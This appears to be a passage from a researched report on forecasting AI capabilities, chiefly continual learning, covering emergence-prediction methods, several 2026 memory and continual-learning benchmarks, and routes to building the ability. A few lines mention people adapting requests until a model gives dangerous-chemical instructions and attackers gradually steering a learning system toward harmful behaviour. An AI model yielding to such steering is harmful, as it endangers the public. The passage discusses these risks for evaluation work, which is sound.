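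The method needs an automatic check for correct answers and a task where guessing almost never works. On a multiple-choice test with four options, lucky guesses would hide any real successes. The method also failed to produce a full curve for three of eight tasks that ask models to follow deliberately odd patterns. The smallest models had no successes in 100,000 attempts, which puts an upper bound of about 0.003% on their success rate. On the other five tasks, success rates accelerated with model size relative to the formula. Hu, Liu and colleagues could fit a more complicated curve to those results afterwards, but they do not claim to have predicted them.

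Continual learning is also harder to test many times. A program can check 100,000 short pieces of code, but each attempt at a long-term memory test requires days' worth of experience before the first question.

Angell's group reduced the number of samples needed by using importance sampling. They altered a copy of the model to make the rare output more common, drew samples from the copy, and weighted each one by how much less likely it was under the original model. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would all be failures about 95% of the time. But the group was looking for harmful answers, which the models could already write and had been trained not to give. For a skill that nobody has seen a model use, researchers may not know how to alter the copy.

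### Predicting a stronger model from a fine-tuned weak one

Snell's group asked whether models that perform at chance can show when a stronger model will start to succeed. They described the expected pattern with a flat line that turns upwards at a corner:

score = B + A · max(E − L, 0)

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score at the floor, and A is how steeply the score climbs. E, which they wanted to predict, is the loss at which the score starts to climb.

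If all the scores are at the floor, E could be anywhere below the lowest loss so far. Fine-tuning gets around this, because a weak model that has practised a task starts to succeed at a higher loss than one that has only seen a few examples in its prompt. More practice moves the corner further. Snell's group therefore fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data, D, and fitted

E(D) = k · (log D)^a + C

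where k, a and C are constants. They then extrapolated down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is the loss at which a model with no fine-tuning should start to succeed.

They fitted the formula to saved copies of a model with 3 billion weights and checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion. The predicted corner was within 0.1 of the true one on the loss scale for all four benchmarks. The researchers then removed the strongest of the small models from the fit to see how early the method would have worked. The method could predict success at 4.3 times the available training compute on the MMLU knowledge test and 3.9 times on school mathematics, but only 2.3 times on a grammar test and 1.9 times on a common sense test.

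They also made a forecast for APPS, a set of hard programming problems of which the largest LLaMA 2 model solved 0.16%. They expected scores to start rising at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, if Meta kept training larger LLaMA 2 models on the same data. They had no such model to test the forecast on.

A fourfold increase in compute is a short range for a forecast. Snell's group compare it with OpenAI's claim to have predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models with a thousandth of the compute, though those abilities had already begun to appear. They also warn that their method may not transfer to models with a different architecture, or to agents that must combine many skills. They do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or only brings out an ability the model already has.

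Fine-tuning serves the same purpose here as hints did in the earlier work on competition mathematics. Both strategies rely on the assumption that more training of the same kind will eventually make this help unnecessary.

### Extrapolating from the most promising cases

A developer may want to know whether a behaviour that never occurred in testing will occur when millions of people use the model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts by estimating the probability that the model will produce the behaviour in response to each test query. Nearly all of these probabilities may be tiny, but they differ, and the largest account for most of the risk.

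The researchers use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall in a straight line as that score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate rarer ones. A test with 1,000 queries covers the top 0.1%, and from the line they can estimate the score at the top 0.001%, the highest to expect among 100,000 queries.

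They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

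A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the forecasts depend heavily on which ten queries happen to score highest. The method also assumes that future queries resemble the test queries, so it doesn't account for people who adapt their requests until one works. Its main limit for forecasting new abilities is that it covers only further use of the same model. It can use a record of no successes to estimate how often that model will succeed, but to forecast over time, a researcher would have to repeat the measurement on successive models and extrapolate the results.

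### Progress inside a model before its score moves

Researchers can also look for progress in a model's internal workings, which might help when its accuracy shows none. In a parity problem, for example, the model sees a string of ones and zeros and must decide whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even, without being told which positions count. If three positions matter and the model has found only two, its accuracy is still no better than chance, because the third can always flip the answer.

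In 2022 Barak and colleagues studied networks learning such problems. Accuracy stayed at chance for a long stretch of training while a measure of the network's internal state climbed steadily. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues found the same pattern in grokking, where a network memorises its training examples long before it starts to get new ones right. They worked out the method a small network had learned for a kind of clock arithmetic, then measured how far that method had developed. These measures improved well before the network's answers to new problems did. In both cases the researchers knew what the solution looked like, so they knew what to measure.

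*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint about small models, uses such a measure to forecast when a model will acquire an ability. The ability is induction, which means expecting one token to follow another because it did so earlier in the text. To learn this, a model first develops a component that attends to the previous token. Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random seeds, and recorded when the measure of that component crossed a fixed threshold. Induction appeared a median of 975 steps later, or about 15% of the training run. Models that crossed the threshold earlier almost always learned induction earlier. A rule based on training loss predicted the order in which the models learned induction equally well, but gave only 50 steps' notice.

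The 975-step gap grew by a factor of 2.3 when Howe halved the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights. But across 80 runs, induction reliably appeared after about 1.19 times as many steps as the warning sign. Howe set a range around that ratio before a new test of five models, and all five fell within it.

Howe also checked for false alarms, which is harder because it requires models that can never learn the skill. In one artificial language, attending to the previous token was useful for a reason other than induction. The component that does this formed in all ten models that could not learn induction, so the warning was wrong every time. A stricter rule, which also required the first signs of copying in the model's output, removed the false alarms.

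Another of Howe's experiments shows how much prediction depends on knowing the solution. A general-purpose measure, designed without reference to the right answers, appeared to predict grokking 34,200 steps ahead. It failed when Howe tested it on new runs, where it responded mostly to changes the experimenter had made to the training. Howe concedes that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. For continual learning, researchers would first have to agree on which internal change to look for.

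### When the mechanism is absent

All these methods assume that the model has at least part of what it needs, but sometimes it does not. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. Howe's one-layer models could not learn induction either, and their induction scores stayed near zero throughout training. In Zhao's addition experiments, one-layer models added numbers of familiar lengths perfectly but failed on longer ones, however wide the researchers made them.

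In a similarly simple case for the long-term storage test, a user tells a model a random ten-digit phone number on Tuesday and asks for it back on Thursday, in a new session without tools. The model's weights have not changed and the number is not in the input, so the model can only guess, with about a one in ten chance of getting each digit right.

A finer score, such as the probability of each correct digit, would stay at one in ten for every larger model of the same design. If the tester sampled 100,000 answers, any correct one would be a lucky guess. Giving the model the first six digits as a hint would not help it guess the seventh. Fine-tuning the model on the number would work, but then the tester would have supplied the update that the model lacks. The first real success depends on when a developer gives the model somewhere to store the number, and earlier scores cannot help predict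 that date.

However, researchers can easily mistake an ordinary failure for a missing mechanism. Given one example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Wei's group reports that GPT-3's developers suspected its architecture or training objective, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change because it was much larger. We can trace where the information is lost in the phone-number case, but nobody has a comparable argument about a model that keeps notes and still fails to improve at its job. Larger models might therefore succeed there without a new design.

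## How continual learning is now measured

Researchers were measuring continual learning long before 2025. They typically trained a network on one task, then on another, and checked how well it could still do the first. If its score on task A fell from 80% to 60% while it learned task B, it had forgotten 20 points. They also measured transfer, the effect of learning one task on the score for another. Forward transfer gives the network a head start on a later task, while backward transfer changes its score on an earlier one.

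A model may show no forgetting because it has learned nothing, so a good result on these measures may mean little. In *Dynamic Mixture of Latent Memories for Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), researchers trained a model with 4 billion weights on mathematics, then science, then code, using separate components for different subjects. Forgetting and both kinds of transfer stayed at zero, as they would have without any training. The evidence that the model had learned was its average score, which ended 10.40% above the original model's.

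Other tests measure recall. LoCoMo, for example, is a benchmark of questions about very long conversations. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) treats recall as narrower than learning, because what a learner gains from experience should also survive delay and interference, change when the world changes, and help with new cases. Many memory tests are offline, and *Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting* argues that offline tests hide how a system reorganises and loses its memories over time.

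*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) notes that most developers of methods for improving agents tune an agent once against a fixed benchmark and report the improvement as if it were a stable property of the method. A single improvement doesn't show whether the next round of experience would add to it or undo it.

Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at UC Berkeley who leads *Continual Learning Bench*, bet in an August 2026 talk that almost any three recent papers on continual learning would use completely different evaluations.

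### A test with something to learn

Asawa explained why giving a model a series of existing benchmark problems and checking whether its scores rise is not a good test of improvement. In the AIME mathematics competition, for example, the problems share no structure, so solving one helps little with the next. Benchmark designers make problems independent so that they can average the results into a single number.

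Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, examined how much the choice of tasks matters when comparing memory designs. They built task sequences in which an agent could reuse earlier solutions, evidence or procedures, and compared them with ordinary sequences that did not guarantee this. Differences between memory designs barely showed on the ordinary sequences but were clearer on the ones built for reuse.

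Asawa's group wrote the tasks in *Continual Learning Bench* (June 2026) from scratch for the same reason. Each task is a sequence of problems that share a hidden structure. A model cannot have learned this structure in training, but it can infer it from earlier problems and from feedback such as error messages and scores. The benchmark has 301 problems in six sequences.

| Domain | Problems | What the system does | What it can learn |
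|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 19 | Fixes issues in a shared codebase | How the code is organised |
| Signal processing | 90 | Maps radio channels from repeated scans | Which channels exist but are silent |
| Epidemiology | 20 | Estimates patient survival across studies | How the studies' definitions relate |
| Databases | 40 | Answers questions about an unfamiliar database | What the obscure names and formats mean |
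| Poker | 120 | Plays against an opponent with a fixed strategy | The opponent's weaknesses |
| Sales | 12 | Forecasts furniture sales | Growth patterns at each store |

In the database task, a column called "vrf" records whether a purchase was verified, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The system may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. A new data engineer would need many queries at first and few by the tenth question. Halfway through, the testers rename tables and reformat columns, so a system that relies on what it learned earlier will get answers wrong until it works out which parts are still true.

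Two or three specialists reviewed each task, spending about two hours on each round. They checked that the task resembled real work and that experience ought to help.

### Separating learning from ability

A strong model can score well on all 40 database questions without learning anything from them. Asawa's group therefore runs every system twice. In one run the system keeps everything it has accumulated, and in the other the testers wipe its memory between problems. The difference between the two scores is the gain. To compare tasks with different scales, the researchers divide it by the room the system had to improve:

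normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

Suppose a system averages 0.20 without its experience and 0.40 with it, and the maximum is 1.0. Its normalised gain is the 0.20 improvement divided by the 0.80 it could have improved, which is 0.25. A better system that goes from 0.60 to 0.70 also has a normalised gain of 0.25, because it improved by 0.10 out of a possible 0.40. The difficulty of individual problems affects the runs both with and without experience, so it largely cancels out.

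A system that goes from 0.05 to 0.30 would have a slightly higher normalised gain, 0.26, while performing much worse than either of the others. Asawa accepts this objection, and his group ranks systems by a separate reward score. It uses the same formula but gives every system the same baseline, the performance of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 without its experience.

Gain also doesn't show how experience helped. On the database task, the top-ranked system's score often fell to zero when the system started without its history, but stayed above a minimum level above zero when it kept that history. Part of its gain therefore came from avoiding complete failures, which is useful but different from improving steadily.

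### What the first results show

The June 2026 paper and the benchmark's live leaderboard cover the same 12 systems but give different figures. The table lists the normalised gain from both. The paper's figures include 95% confidence intervals where the researchers had enough runs to calculate them, and the leaderboard's figures are as of late November 2026.

| Model | How it keeps its experience | June 2026 | November 2026 |
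|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in its input | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 24.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 24.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history in its input | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% ± 2.5 | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 15.6% |
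| Claude Opus 4.7 | Full history in its input | 19.5% ± 4.1 | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Full history in its input | 16.4% ± 3.8 | 15.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4% ± 3.0 | 8.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history in its input | 6.2% ± 3.8 | 3.6% |

Keeping the full history in the input is plain in-context learning. With the notepad, the model keeps its own notes and sees them at the next step. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE keeps a playbook that it updates after every problem. Claude Code and Codex, coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, hold one long conversation and compress it as it grows.

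Every system did better with its experience than without it, and all eleven confidence intervals exclude zero. On this measure, leading models showed some continual learning in June 2026.

The paper's main result is that plain in-context learning beat the dedicated memory systems. Sonnet 4.6 with its full history had the highest gain and the highest reward in June. The results are less clear when systems are compared on the same model. The full history beat the notepad by seven points with Sonnet 4.6, but the notepad did better with Gemini 3.1 Pro. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched the full history's gain in June and exceeded it in November, though the full history still produced a higher reward. The full history also cost about $18 per run, compared with $63 for ACE. The results support the more modest conclusion that elaborate memory systems have not yet reliably justified their cost.

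Asawa suspects that writing a belief down makes a model less likely to revise it. Plain models also struggle to revise their beliefs. In the sales task, an agent overestimated demand for bed frames in New York and lowered its forecast. When the new forecast turned out to be too low, the agent went back to its original one instead of choosing a number in between.

The average also hides large differences between tasks. The top-ranked system learned most clearly in sales forecasting and radio monitoring, and hardly at all in software engineering, poker or epidemiology. Specialists had judged that the structure in the epidemiology task could be learned, but no system found it.

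The researchers tested whether systems keep what they learn when the environment changes. They counted the gain on the first problem after a change as stability, since the system could rely only on older experience, and the gain on later problems as plasticity. GPT-5.4 with its full history showed virtually no stability and improved by adapting to each new environment. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable, but it adapted less well to new information. A system can therefore show an overall gain and still be weak on the part of the definition that requires keeping earlier improvements.

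### More comparisons with and without experience

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) made a similar comparison. It used five sequences of 100 tasks, drawn from existing benchmarks and covering healthcare, law, mathematics, finance and office work. The tasks were ordered so that later ones could reuse skills from earlier ones. After each task, the agent received feedback and could write or revise "skills", which are documents describing how to do something. In the control, the researchers erased the agent's history and skills before every task.

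The models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7. Experience improved the score in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and subject, and raised the average by 0.078, or 16.9%, which implies an average of about 0.46 without experience. These figures cover only tasks where the agent produced a valid output both with and without experience. If the maximum score is 1, the average rose by about 14% of the largest possible gain, which is within the range of gains on *Continual Learning Bench*.

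The researchers then removed the skill documents but left the earlier tasks and feedback in GPT-5.3-Codex's context. Across three subjects, the model averaged 0.466 without experience, 0.605 with context alone and 0.602 with skills. Written skills helped on some tasks that required a precise procedure or format. On healthcare tasks that a program checks, for example, the score rose from 0.25 to 0.50. Context alone did better on open-ended work. GPT-4o wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex (384 versus 205) but reused them less often.

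The biggest comparison is in *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues at Apple, 2026), which tested ten models on MetaClaw, a benchmark that simulates 30 days of work as a personal assistant. Each model ran without memory and with several memory systems inside two harnesses, Claude Code and Hermes. In all 70 comparisons, the model scored higher with memory than without it. In Claude Code, for instance, the harness's own memory raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 48.8% to 65.0%. Adding a separate memory system did not reliably improve on the harness's own memory, much as Asawa's group had found.

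Robotics researchers have begun to use the same kind of control. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) has 100 advanced tasks for embodied agents, which act in physical or simulated surroundings. An agent attempts each advanced task either without practice or after practising on two related basic tasks. The attempts without practice matter because an agent that does well after practice may already have been good at the task.

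### What the Continual Learning Exam isolates

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) has a similar name but a different design. More than 50 specialists wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments within one job. In one task, an engineer at a chip company first compares two versions of a processor design, then diagnoses a bug, adapts the fix, checks the security of the result and finally writes a notice for customers. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next, and assignments it never reaches count as failures.

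The Exam tested 11 models in 17 combinations with different harnesses. The models' weights stayed frozen, but each harness could carry notes and skills through all 120 tasks. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.17% of the 600 levels when it could submit only once per level, and 47.67% when it could revise a failed submission after feedback. It passed every level in 28 of the 120 tasks.

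The difference between those two results combines the value of feedback with the value of a second attempt, so it is not a gain in the earlier sense. The harness keeps its experience in both runs. The developers acknowledge that a fair test of knowledge retained across tasks would need another run with the same model, tasks, feedback and budgets, but with the harness reset to its starting state before each task. Without that run, nobody can tell how much of the 47.67% came from experience and how much Opus 5 would have scored anyway.

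The drop in scores at higher levels also doesn't settle whether Opus 5 failed to build on earlier work. With feedback, it passed the first level of 86% of the ladders and the fifth level of 23%, but the rule about unreached levels meant that these percentages could never rise. Among the ladders where it reached a given level, it passed 66% at the second level, 69% at the third, 85% at the fourth and 70% at the fifth. These rates don't decline steadily, though the ladders it climbed furthest may also have been the easier ones.

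Given the same feedback, the same six models passed an average of 28.17% of levels with the Hermes-Agent harness and 16.75% with the OpenClaw harness. Better memory could explain the difference, but so could better handling of files and tools.

Grading adds some uncertainty. An AI grader agreed with human judgements on 96.86% of individual checklist items, but a level has about 27 items on average and an agent must satisfy all of them to pass. If disagreements were independent, more than half of the levels would contain at least one disagreement. Disagreements probably cluster, and many would not change the verdict, but verdicts on whole levels must be less certain than those on single items.

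The Exam lets testers start an agent partway up a ladder with the files it would have produced at earlier levels. They could use this to isolate learning by comparing an agent that starts at level four with one that has worked through the first three levels and has the same files. Any difference in performance would come from what the second agent learned in those three levels.

### Context, notes and weights

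Whether these results count as continual learning depends on where the system keeps what it has learned. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, May 2026) proposes three levels. CL1 is in-context learning, CL2 is learning through an external store such as a file of notes, and CL3 is learning that changes the system's own parameters, such as its weights.

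Leading models now have measured gains at the first two levels. Full-history systems on *Continual Learning Bench* belong to CL1, while Mem0, notepads and skill files belong to CL2. Anyone who accepts notes and tools as continual learning, as Subramani's group does, can use these scores to measure it. Henning, who wants a learner to refine its internal representations, could reasonably reply that these systems have only become better at using notes.

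There is much less evidence at CL3. Asawa's group did not test methods that update weights, partly because it lacked the computing power, and Asawa doubts that many existing ones could handle realistic tasks. The Exam kept all weights fixed. Pacchiardi's group describes context and memory features as already widely used, but weight changes after deployment as a subject of research. The ability of leading models to learn through lasting weight updates therefore seems largely unmeasured, rather than measured and found to be zero.

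Researchers do have results for smaller models. In the experiment with mathematics, science and code, the new method was the only one tested that left the model better on average at the end of the sequence. With the other methods, later training eroded earlier skills. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces a test built from news events, changes to software and users' changing personal histories. The paper reports systematic failures in both methods that retrieve stored information and methods that train the model on it.

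Apple's researchers also changed weights, but they did so to make a 4-billion-weight model work better with its harness and memory. This raised its accuracy on unseen MetaClaw tasks by up to 11.8 points. They trained the model before the test, and during the test it learned through its notes as usual. The result shows that developers can train models directly to use memory better. Scores may rise quickly once they start, though some of the rise may come from practice on tasks that resemble the tests.

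Results on *Continual Learning Bench* cannot be converted into a score for long-term memory storage on the AGI test by Hendrycks and colleagues, where GPT-5 scored zero in 2025. That test rules out both a history in the input and outside notes, so a system could have a large gain on *Continual Learning Bench* and still score zero on storage.

### Is there a progress curve yet?

The *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard cannot provide a progress curve yet, because in late November 2026 it still listed only the 12 systems from the June paper. The website that hosts it already showed results for newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on several other benchmarks.

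Apple's comparison includes two versions of Claude Opus on the same benchmark, and their gains from memory show no clear trend. Opus 4.6 and the later Opus 4.8 scored almost the same without memory, so they had similar room to improve. With Claude Code's own memory, Opus 4.6 gained 16.2 points and Opus 4.8 gained 11.8. Opus 4.8 gained less than Opus 4.6 with four of the seven memory arrangements and more with the other three. Its average gain was 18.4 points, compared with 20.3 for Opus 4.6.

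The August study covers a longer period, but with different kinds of model. Gains did not rise steadily with release date. The average gain was 0.077 for GPT-4o, from May 2024, 0.098 for GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, and 0.058 for Claude Opus 4.7, the newest of the three. Claude Opus 4.7 was also the strongest without experience, so it had less room to improve, and the gains are not adjusted for that.

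Henning's second premise has become weaker since October 2025. People who define continual learning broadly can no longer say that it has no measurable progress, because several benchmarks now measure it and find gains above zero. But nobody has established how fast those gains are growing, or whether they are growing at all, so there is not yet a progress curve that could support an extrapolation.

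Trends in general ability are a poor guide to gains from continual learning. Asawa wanted his tasks to be insensitive to raw ability, so that a hypothetical GPT-6 that learned in the same way as GPT-5 would gain no more. Gains also vary widely among models with the same memory arrangement. In June, among models given their full histories, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2%, while Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model from an earlier generation, gained 16.4%. These results suggest that the relation between general ability and gain is too inconsistent for an observational scaling law of the kind Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed.

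Researchers could build a curve now by running older models through the same tests. They would need to keep the harness fixed and do many runs. If two models' scores each have an error range of ±4 points, the difference between them has a range of about ±5.7, so a smaller improvement from one generation to the next would be hard to distinguish from noise. Floor effects would also limit how far back the curve could go, since Asawa's group warns that its tasks require the ability of a leading model.

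### Following a system after release

Even a good series of gains would measure learning only over the length of experience that the tests cover. The sequences in *Continual Learning Bench* run from 12 to 120 problems, and MetaClaw covers 30 simulated working days. An employee faces thousands of problems and is expected to remain competent throughout. Asawa asks whether in-context learning would get worse over that many problems, and whether methods that update weights would then look better. Models already become less accurate when their input grows very long, which is some reason to expect in-context learning to get worse.

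Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluators should track a system's behaviour over time. A test at release describes a frozen model reasonably well, because every user gets the same one. Once a system learns from use, copies that start out identical will develop differently with different users. A medical assistant that learns from sympathetic conversations might become worse at reasoning about patients' privacy. An attacker could also steer a system gradually towards harmful behaviour through requests that each look harmless.

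Because testing every copy after every update is impractical, Pacchiardi's group propose putting a system through many long sequences of experience before release. Testers would pause its learning at intervals, measure its abilities and tendencies (such as how often it refuses harmful requests), and let it continue. The records would show the range of ways the system can develop. Researchers could also use them to train a monitor that forecasts, with a stated uncertainty, how a particular copy will behave after a certain amount of further experience.

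This kind of forecast may have its own limits. Weather forecasts fail at long range because tiny differences in the starting conditions grow exponentially, and a learning system might be equally sensitive to small differences in its experience. It might also have several stable patterns of behaviour, and tests might find only some of them. One pair of similar histories that led to very different behaviour would prove that a system is sensitive to small differences, but no number of test runs without such a pair could prove that it isn't. Pacchiardi's group present these as possibilities to investigate, and recommend starting with the context and memory features of today's systems. They also suggest that developers choose learning methods whose effects are easier to predict, for example by limiting how much experience a system can accumulate before someone checks it.

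## Forecasting from the ways a capability could be built

A forecaster who has no progress curve for continual learning can list the possible routes to building it, split each one into the parts it needs, check which parts are already improving measurably, and estimate when the slowest part will be ready. A route works only when all of its parts do, and the capability arrives as soon as one route works.

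This example uses invented numbers to show how the estimates combine. Suppose a route needs three parts, each with an 80% chance of working by the end of 2028. If the parts are independent, the chance that all three work is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Using the slowest part's 80% for the whole route would be right only if one advance would deliver all three. Adding an independent second route with a 30% chance raises the chance that at least one route works to 1 − (0.49 × 0.70), or about 66%.

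The method is easiest when the parts have progress curves of their own. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use it to forecast "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Each year, hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending grows to about 2.5 times the previous year's level, and algorithms need about a third as much compute for the same result. Together, these increase effective compute a little over 11-fold, which they round down to tenfold. They find it much harder to predict what abilities the extra compute will bring. For that, they list four routes beyond human-level AI and the obstacles on each, but leave how large those obstacles are as an open research question.

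### Reasoning from the difficulty of the task

Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extending trends works better for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level, and that reasoning from first principles works better for tasks it can't. By this he means estimating a task's difficulty from the brain's abilities and resources, the supply of training data, and the cost of reward signals (the feedback that tells a system whether it succeeded).

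Erdil's case against extrapolation rests on past failures. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne assumed that a computer could do a task only if a programmer could specify the rules for it, and deep learning proved them wrong over the next decade. Later writers described AI as a "prediction machine" because the systems of the 2010s were good at prediction, and they did not foresee generative AI. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do omits programming, mathematics and image generation. Erdil chose these cases to support his argument, and his best-known example of the alternative method cannot be checked yet. It is Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI for 2029, which combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with the trend in hardware.

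Erdil's own estimate starts from the fact that the brain exists. For any mental task a person can do, he reasons, four resources must be enough:

- about 10^15 operations per second to run the system
- about 10^24 operations to train it, since a person has lived for roughly a billion seconds by the age of 30
- as much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime
- a learning algorithm of well under 100 megabytes, because it has to fit in the genome, which evolution found with less than 10^45 operations of search

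Erdil thinks developers already have the first three for most tasks and lack only the algorithm. He assumes that the computation needed to find it is equally likely to fall at any order of magnitude between what developers have used so far (somewhere from 10^26 to 10^30 operations) and 10^45. If the total they have used grows a thousandfold by 2030, the search will cover three more orders of magnitude. The chance of finding the algorithm by then is three in 15, or 20%, with the higher starting point and three in 19, or 16%, with the lower one. Erdil takes 20% and halves it because the model may be wrong, which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He then says the true figure should be higher, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

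A human-level AI would presumably have to learn on the job as people do, so Erdil's 10% is also a minimum for continual learning of that quality. The estimate usefully covers routes nobody has thought of, but it depends heavily on treating every order of magnitude as equally likely, which he does because he has no simple way to narrow the range.

Reward signals are especially difficult for continual learning because a workplace gives feedback rarely and late. Dwarkesh Patel worries that an AI doing office tasks on a computer may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies that most such tasks divide into steps that somebody can check sooner. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, says that people on the job notice when something has gone well or badly, and then learn a lot from that one event. AI systems are worse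 at judging their own work reliably and at learning from few examples, but he considers these differences of degree and says both are shrinking.

### How large an advance it needs

Khoja and Hiscott sort the gaps between current models and AGI by the size of the advance needed to close each one. The smallest is "business-as-usual" research and engineering, which brings steady, incremental gains. Next is a "standard breakthrough", on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024. The largest is a "paradigm shift" that reshapes the field, as pretrained transformers did.

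They put almost every gap except continual learning in the first group, based on several kinds of evidence. Scores for visual memory are rising, with GPT-4o at 38.8% and GPT-5 at 59.7% on MindCube, a test of spatial memory. For hallucination and speech, they point to developers that already do better. Anthropic's Claude models hallucinate much less than GPT-5, and the start-up Sesame AI has better voice models than the largest companies, so better methods evidently exist. Their evidence is weakest for intuitive physics, where the best models barely beat chance and they expect general progress to help.

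None of this evidence was available for continual learning in October 2025, when scores were not rising and no developer had a solution to copy. Khoja and Hiscott did not think longer inputs could substitute for continual learning, so they concluded that it needs a dedicated long-term store, perhaps in the form of lasting changes to the weights.

They thought it would not take a paradigm shift because the leading companies were putting substantial resources into the problem and some of the ideas were already available. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested in August 2025 that developers might train a model specially to learn from its input, or even update its weights partway through. But executives have commercial reasons to sound confident, and having ideas doesn't show how long any of them will take. Patel points out that reasoning models took about two years to arrive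 after GPT-4, although the method looks simple in hindsight. Mowshowitz thinks developers spent most of that time coming up with the idea and committing to it, and that the work itself took about four months.

Others would classify continual learning differently. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, expects AGI to come from algorithms that resemble the brain's and never stop learning, with no separate training stage. That would put continual learning among the paradigm shifts. By early 2026, several commentators had instead come to think that ordinary engineering might be enough.

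### Keeping the weights fixed

One route keeps the model's weights fixed and relies on notes, skill files and longer inputs. The system has to record the right lessons, find them when they are relevant, and use them to do better work.

The policy analyst Dean Ball changed his mind about this route in February 2026 after using two coding agents, Codex 5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. When he gave Opus a complex project, it looked through his earlier projects for similar problems. It might warn him that a dataset needed a non-obvious preparation step before it would work with a certain tool, because the same problem had come up in an unrelated project two months earlier. An engineer would learn such things over weeks or months on the job, and Ball saw no reason not to call this learning too.

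Mowshowitz predicted in the same month that skills and context would mostly solve continual learning, that the result would be "plenty good enough", and that this would be clear within the year. He also gave a practical reason to avoid changing the weights. Developers release a better model every few months, so anyone who has trained private lessons into the old one must repeat the work or keep using the older model.

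Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes about AI, argued that in-context learning is almost all you need. As a model reads, its attention mechanism builds a temporary store of information about the text. The weights stay fixed, but the store makes the model behave as if they had changed, and in simple cases one layer of attention does the equivalent of a small training step. Even so, he expects attempts at continual learning to convert this store into a small change to the weights, so that the next session begins with an empty store and a slightly different model. He doubts this will add much while new models keep coming out so quickly.

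Patel had made the opposite case in June 2025, before the agents that impressed Ball existed. He compares the notes route to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student gets one try, leaves at the first mistake, and writes instructions for the next, who has never touched the instrument. No student learns to play, however good the instructions become. When he writes an essay with a model, its suggestions are poor for the first few paragraphs and then improve as it picks up his preferences, but it loses what it learned when the session ends. Sometimes a coding agent undoes an improvement they had worked hard on together, because it dropped the reason for the change when it summarised the conversation to save space.

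Mowshowitz thinks better technique would fix much of this. Patel could give the model a file of past edits in his own style, and he or the agent could write the reason for each improvement into the code as a comment. Unlike the saxophone students, a model can receive hundreds of thousands of words of context at once and retry from the same state.

*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) measures how much knowledge a model loses when it summarises its history. After three rounds of compression, the model retained 36.8% of the knowledge, an average loss of more than a quarter each round. Training the same kind of material into the weights preserved 80.4%. Compression did the most damage to corrections about how to do something and to facts about particular projects, while general knowledge survived better. These results support Patel's complaint about summaries, but they don't rule out Mowshowitz's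 remedy of keeping important lessons in permanent files.

The two sides agree that written records can convey facts, conventions and known pitfalls. They disagree about whether records can also convey skills that are hard to put into words, and whether a large enough record of examples can replace practice. The benchmark gains measured in 2026 were real but modest, and there were none on some tasks where there was something to learn, so they do not yet confirm Mowshowitz's prediction. Turning the record into better judgement looks like the slowest part of this route.

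### Updating the weights

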